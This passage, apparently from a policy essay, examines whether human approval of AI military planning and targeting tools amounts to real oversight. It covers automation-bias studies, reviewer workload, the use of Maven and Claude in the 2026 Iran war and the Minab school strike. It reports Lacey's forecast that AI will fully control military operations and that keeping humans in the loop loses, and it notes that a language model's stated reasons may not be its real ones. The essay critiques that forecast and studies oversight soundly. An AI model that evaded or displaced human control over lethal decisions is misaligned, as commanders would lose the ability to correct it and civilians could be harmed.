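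Congress may add more detail. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would require systems to let operators supervise and intervene, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. It would also require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026).

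British and NATO rules apply more broadly in principle. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its broader principles and the later policy on dependable AI apply to all military AI and require clear human responsibility and defined means of human control. NATO's 2021 principles also cover AI applications in general and call for human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of these documents sets a minimum time for review. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

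International negotiations have concentrated on weapons. The UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security reports that governments still disagree about how to define them. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. Those recommendations do not cover a planning tool, but the Red Cross has separately argued for keeping human judgement in any military use of AI with serious consequences for people's lives.

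The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whatever software helped to plan it, and the commander who orders the attack has to take precautions to spare civilians. This law is used to judge the attack, but it contains no rule on how many of a tool's suggestions one officer at a headquarters can sensibly approve in an hour.

### Does approval mean review?

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They have good reason to worry, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects skilled people doing careful work.

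The clearest numbers come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled much less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to about 45 per cent.

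In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, a task closer to war, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI system. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more trusting of AI than no course would. However, the participants were members of the public, and identifying an aircraft is much simpler than judging a plan.

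Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. The figure is roughly plausible for a hard task, but Brittain-Hale and Soldaat do not describe the tasks involved, and it should not be used to predict how often a particular staff would miss an error.

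Adding a human doesn't always improve on the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making a decision, as approving a plan does.

Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's plans are bad and a rushed officer rejects 40 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 100 plans, six bad ones still get through, compared with ten without the officer's review. That reduction is useful, but it is far less protection than "a human approves every plan" seems to imply.

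A headquarters can detect this failure without waiting for a disaster. If 10 per cent of plans are bad, the chance that 50 in a row are all good is only about 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰), so an officer who has approved 50 in a row has almost certainly let a bad one through. If approval times fall from four minutes to 40 seconds as the workload rises, while the plans are as long as before, the officer has probably stopped checking some of them.

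### One hundred hours of reading

In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, a single tool produced 6,000 options in an hour. At one minute per option, checking them all would take 100 hours, or an eight-hour shift for 13 officers. If the tool ran continuously, 100 officers would have to be checking options at any one time to keep up.

No commander needs to approve all 6,000 options, because they answered only about 20 problems, with roughly 300 options for each. If an officer spent ten minutes on each of three options per problem, the work would take ten hours, and five officers could finish it in two. That would be a much better use of their time than spending a minute on every option.

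If the tool ranks its own options, the top three may be small variations on one plan, or may all depend on the same fault in the simulation. Reading only the best-ranked options saves time, but it makes the ranking one of the most important decisions in the process. The evaluator therefore has to test the ranking too, by having experts read a random sample of the options the tool discarded. If they often find good plans among them, the tool is narrowing the commander's choice too much.

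### What helps an officer to refuse

The commander should receive only a few options, and they should differ in ways that matter. At the river, one plan might use the bridge, another might use the ford, and a third might delay the crossing until dark. Three plans that all use the bridge but send different companies first would give the commander very little choice. Software should already have removed any plan that breaks a rule or exceeds a weapon's range.

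The system should show the few facts each option depends on, with their source and age. "The ford takes 110 vehicles an hour (simulation file, no measurement)" gives an officer something specific to question, unlike "Recommended: move to the ford". An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that software should log why it chose one course of action over another. Such a log helps an investigator afterwards, but the reason a language model gives may not be its real one. An officer can still check whether the ford is passable without knowing whether that fact influenced the model.

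An officer who makes a rough plan before seeing the agent's plan has something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on AI advice, including one in which they decided first (*To Trust or to Think*). These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. Participants liked them less, so officers under pressure will probably try to skip the step. A five-minute sketch is enough for most plans. If the officer's sketch and the agent's plan differ, the officer should find out why before approving either.

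Planted errors measure how many mistakes reviewers miss and help keep reviewers alert. People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), people searching images for target objects missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. As an agent improves and its mistakes become rarer, reviewers are therefore more likely to miss each one. Planted errors make bad plans less rare, but they are dangerous in a live headquarters. The safest method is to insert old or invented reports into a separate review queue with no connection to the units.

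An officer also needs enough time to reject the agent's plan and write another. Suppose a company has to move at 15:30, reviewing a plan takes eight minutes, and writing a replacement takes 12. The agent then has to deliver its plan by 15:10. If the plan arrives at 15:25, rejecting it would leave the company without orders at 15:30, so almost any officer would approve even a mediocre plan. The headquarters should set the 15:10 deadline in advance and keep a simple fallback order ready in case the agent misses it.

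The officer on duty should know the task well enough to see what is missing. The radiologists' results suggest that experienced reviewers resist bad advice much better than junior ones. A headquarters that puts its best planner on the day shift and a new lieutenant on the night shift should therefore give the agent less freedom at night. The approving officer must also be able to refuse without justifying the delay to someone whose job is to increase use of the tool.

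### Maven, the Iran war and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the most important operational case so far, but the public evidence about it is poor. US Central Command used Claude through Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines many sources of data to support targeting. According to CSIS, the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme of record in March.

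Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, says Maven made targeting five times faster and Claude increased the speed a further tenfold, and attributes over 13,000 strikes in 38 days to this capability. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes reports that the Pentagon used AI to recommend hundreds of targets, rank them and even evaluate whether attacking them was legal.

A high rate of strikes makes hasty approval more likely but does not prove it. Thirteen thousand strikes in 38 days is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. Spending an hour checking each one would have taken 43 officers a day, working eight-hour shifts. A large command could have provided them, but whether it did is not publicly known.

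One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials allege that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI were to blame. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

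Minab is neither a proven case of automation bias nor proof that the software worked properly. Amodei's statement that a human decides is compatible with every explanation in the press reports. The remedy depends on the explanation. If the intelligence was out of date, the approving officer needed to see its age. If someone ignored a warning, the headquarters needed a way for warnings to stop a strike. If officers relied too much on the software, they may have needed more time or fewer targets.

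An official account would therefore have to state who or what first proposed the target, how old the information was and whether the officer could see its date. It would also have to give the time the officer spent on the decision and the number of other targets they approved that day. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell which arrangement was used, even if the written procedure required a human to approve each strike.

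The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon would not have settled this question. According to Liang, the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Neither safeguard, as Liang describes them, would cover a tool that recommends targets for human approval. Liang reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, and the Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a designation the company is challenging.

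### The case for delegating more, and the case against

Lacey thinks arguments about how to keep humans in the loop will soon be irrelevant. He expects AI to have full control of military operations after 2030, at least in the decisive early engagements, and writes that any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose. Commander's intent would then be the main human contribution, because the fighting would move so fast that people would have to state what they want before it starts. His forecast depends on AI matching humans at every cognitive task, which he expects by 2035 even on a cautious estimate.

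He is already right about some engagements. An officer can't usefully approve each shot at 30 incoming missiles, and Directive 3000.09 accordingly exempts supervised defences from its senior review. In these cases, people decide when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. If more of war becomes like missile defence, clear intent and enforceable limits will matter more than approval.

Many command decisions are slower than that. At the river, an artillery exchange may take seconds, but the staff has hours to decide where to cross and whether to cross at all. Delegating those decisions would gain little, because the enemy cannot exploit a few minutes' delay in a decision that takes effect the next day. Lacey's figures on Maven also concern how fast a military can find and strike targets, which is different from achieving the purpose of a war. And if humans contribute only the intent,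 their control depends on whether agents follow it when the plan fails, which no published study appears to have tested with a real commander.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear that using AI will weaken the judgement that command depends on. They start from the Prussian war theorist Clausewitz, who wrote of *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. Officers develop this ability by making decisions, so on this view an officer who has spent ten years approving a machine's plans will not have learned to recognise a plan that should be refused.

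They add two dangers that human approval does not remove. If many headquarters use similar models, they may all overlook the same deception. System designers may also make political choices that commanders never see, such as how much weight a ranking gives to civilian harm. Their remedies include written accounts of the commander's reasoning, people whose job is to challenge the plan, and the ability to carry on without the tool.

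The argument about lost skill is plausible, but it rests more on Clausewitz and general research on automation than on measurements of officers. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills. An evaluator could start by giving the same new anomalies to officers who have used the tool for a year and officers who have not, with neither group using it during the test. If the first group matched the commander's intent 45 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent, about 170 independent episodes per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

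Lacey would have reason to want that test too, because he insists that officers must understand war more deeply as machines take over its conduct. Someone has to write the intent, foresee how an agent might misread it and decide which losses are acceptable. If the tools prevent officers from learning to do this, delegation will weaken the one human contribution it still relies on. Armies that delegate more therefore have to make officers plan and command regularly without the agent, even when it would do better.
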